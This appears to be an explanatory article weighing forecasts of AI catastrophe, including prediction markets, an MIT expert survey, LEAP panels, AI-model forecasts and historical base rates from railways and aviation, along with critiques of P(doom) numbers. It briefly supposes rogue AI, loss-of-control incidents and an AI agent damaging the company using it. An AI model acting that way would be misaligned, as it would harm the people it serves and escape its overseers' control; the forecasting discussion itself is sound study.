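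Manifold's market on when a rogue AI will first kill a million people had eight traders in February 2026. It showed a 36% chance of this happening by 2050 and a 31% chance of it happening between 2075 and 2100. A trader who finds the second figure implausible would have to tie up their mana for most of a century to profit from betting against it.

Two Manifold markets with deadlines at the end of 2026 also had few traders. In May, 26 traders gave a 25% chance of a loss-of-control incident that does more than $100 million of damage. In April, seven traders gave a 21% chance that an AI agent would seriously damage a company worth more than $10 billion that was using it. Both prices predate the Hugging Face breach.

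### The MIT survey

On a quick reading, the 272 experts in the MIT survey seem to give a larger catastrophe higher odds than LEAP's forecasters give a smaller one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities will cause catastrophic harm within five years, and a 21.0% chance for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave 18 of the 24 kinds of risk in the survey at least a 10% chance of reaching the top level of MIT's severity scale, which starts at a million deaths or $100 billion of damage.

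The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons in between. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of severity. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

Several differences in method make the results look more alarming than LEAP's.

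The harm could come from a steady flow of ordinary losses as well as from a single event. In a pilot, the researchers had set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion partly because some of the risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year. Cybercrime could reach even the higher threshold through accumulated losses. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025. Even if AI progress is slow, LEAP's experts expect $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Interpolating between those forecasts gives a total of about $170 billion from 2026 to 2030. If AI were responsible for 60% of that, the damage it caused through American cybercrime alone would exceed $100 billion.

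The harm did not have to be physical or financial either. Experts gave an 18.0% chance of catastrophe from AI concentrating power in too few hands. Some may have been thinking about the collapse of democracy, which would not count for LEAP unless it also killed people or cost enough money.

MIT's figures are also means, while LEAP's are medians. A few very high answers can raise a mean far above the median, so a newspaper could accurately report either of two very different numbers as what the researchers in a survey think. For example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a November 2026 study, cites a survey of 1,321 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% and whose mean was 16.2%.

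Finally, the experts gave the 21.5% estimate assuming that governments and companies would take no new precautions against AI risks. When they assumed sensible, cost-effective precautions instead, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and their estimate for competition between AI developers fell from about 17% to 7%. LEAP's panellists were forecasting what will actually happen, which presumably includes some precautions.

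Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 24 risks into one probability that at least one of them causes a catastrophe, because they did not ask about the joint probability and the risks probably depend on each other. The risks also overlap. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, the attack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If instead every catastrophe in the other categories also counted under the most dangerous one, the combined chance would be only 21.5%. The survey's estimates don't determine where the combined chance lies between these two figures.

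Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts specialise in AI risk, have no proven record as forecasters, and may have been more worried than those who didn't take part. They also describe the results as broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but this is a loose standard, since estimates of 2% and 20% would meet it.

### Catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity

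Forecasters give much lower probabilities to an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. LEAP's median expert gives it a 2% chance by 2050, compared with 62% for the smaller event. Some panellists explained that they expected a smaller disaster to happen first and prompt governments to impose protections.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading models.

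| Forecast of an AI catastrophe that kills about 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Metaculus, early 2025 | No figure | No figure | About 13% |

The Metaculus figure combines the answers to two questions. Forecasters gave a 33% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause this century, and a 40% chance that AI would be the cause if one happened. They disagreed widely about the second number, with a quarter of them putting it below 15% and another quarter above 75%.

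The table shows how much the forecasts depend on the speed of AI progress. In LEAP's slow scenario, AI only assists human workers, while in its rapid scenario, AI matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work. The experts' estimate for 2050 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous a given AI system would be and still give very different forecasts, because they disagree about when anyone will build it.

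AIRO's models give a 0.01% chance of such a catastrophe within 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030. This implies an average yearly risk of about 0.14% after the first 12 months, 14 times as high as in that first period. The estimates also differ between models. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

### How long railways and aircraft took

Another way to forecast the first AI catastrophe is to look at how long earlier technologies took to have theirs. The Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in England in 1825. Seventeen years later, in 1842, a train derailed and caught fire near Versailles, killing at least 50 people. Daily flights between London and Paris began in 1919, and 11 years later the British airship R101 crashed in France, killing 48. If we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the same intervals would put AI's first mass-casualty accident between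 2033 and 2039.

This comparison is a useful answer to anyone reassured by AI's first four years, because trains and aircraft also went more than a decade without a disaster on this scale. It is much less useful for predicting when one might happen.

The intervals depend on which events mark their start and end. The R101 was an experimental government airship, and its death toll was just below LEAP's threshold. No airliner crash killed 50 people until the 1940s, about three decades after the first scheduled aeroplane service began in Florida in 1914. The starting date for AI is even less clear. Counting from Tesla's release of Autopilot in 2015 would move the predicted accident to between 2026 and 2032, but banks and armed forces used machine learning long before Autopilot.

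The answer also depends on the choice of technologies. The first nuclear power station to supply a grid opened in 1954, 32 years before Chernobyl, but microwave ovens have never had a comparable accident. A sample limited to technologies with famous disasters would wrongly suggest that every technology has one.

Even if railways and aviation are the right comparisons, two accidents in a combined 28 years are very little evidence. They suggest a risk of about 7% a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 18% if the risk is constant. LEAP's estimates are well inside this range, and Manifold's average is only slightly above it, so the comparison does little to show which is right.

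Counting years also leaves out how people use a technology. A train carries hundreds of people, so one failure can kill many at once, whereas a chatbot usually talks to one person at a time. But ChatGPT reached about 800 million weekly users within three years, and they all rely on a handful of models that can share the same flaw. AI's involvement in a disaster can also be harder to establish than the train's was at Versailles. If AI only has to contribute to the deaths, its interval may already have ended at Minab, after three years and three months.

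There are no past cases of human extinction to count, so researchers have to use more distant comparisons. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) considers other threats that people have plausibly alleged could cause extinction, such as asteroids and bioweapons. The weighted arithmetic mean of the estimates was 0.0054% and the weighted geometric mean was 0.00037%, so the method of averaging alone changes the answer by a factor of about 15. Whether AI is much like these other threats is a separate question.

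### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that a figure like this sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Her article also shows, probably unintentionally, how easily such figures change as people repeat them. After quoting Hubinger's "within the next decade", she described his estimate as a chance of more than 10% by 2030, which more than doubles the implied yearly risk.

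Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, also argues that the usual way to hold forecasters to account, setting a deadline and checking what happened, is not much use when they predict human extinction. He doubts that even a correct number would help much. He describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not think seriously about what kind of machines would supply it, so even a good forecast could not have warned it about laptops. Similarly, a government that knew the chance of an AI disaster was 62% would still not know whether to inspect power grids or missile targeting.

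The disagreement among experts is also a reason to doubt their estimates. In the survey of 1,321 AI researchers, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. AI models' estimates vary much less. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* found that the middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, with a median of 10%. But models are trained on much of the same text, in which people often suggest 10%, so the similarity of their estimates may only reflect that text.

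These objections are strongest against forecasts of extinction. LEAP's question about 50 deaths has a threshold and a deadline, so it will eventually have an answer. Harford accepts that smaller losses are observable and might be evidence about larger risks. It is hard to know how strong that evidence would be. LEAP's experts think an event that kills 50 people is about 30 times as likely by 2050 as one that kills a tenth of humanity, but data on small accidents cannot directly confirm that ratio.

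Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, replies that people already make this kind of estimate. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing useful can be done before a disaster happens, but it works better for estimating a disaster's cost than its probability. An insurer can list the buildings near a possible target and work out what a bomb would destroy without knowing how likely an attack is.

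People who have to act need a probability estimate, even a poor one. An insurer selling a policy that pays $1 billion after a qualifying disaster would have to charge about $30 million a year to break even if the risk is 3%, and $210 million if it is 21%. That range is uncomfortably wide, but either price is a better guide than assuming the risk is zero. A government deciding whether to require basic safety tests might make the same choice at 3% as at 21%.

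AI forecasters, which already match the best humans on ordinary questions, may eventually narrow the range of estimates. Alexander points out that researchers still need to learn how quickly this accuracy drops on less ordinary questions, and AIRO's questions are among the least ordinary. If its models assign an event a 0.01% chance, checking whether they are right would take tens of thousands of similar questions. AIRO's figures can also change quickly, or at least people report them differently. In September, the institute put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 6%, while Harford's column in October gave less than 5%.

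Changes in a forecast may be more informative than its level. If the institute asked the same panel the same question every year, the effects of threshold, wording and membership would mostly cancel out. A rise from 62% to 75% after a year of AI break-ins would show that the evidence had made people who follow it closely more worried, even if nobody could tell whether 62% had been right.
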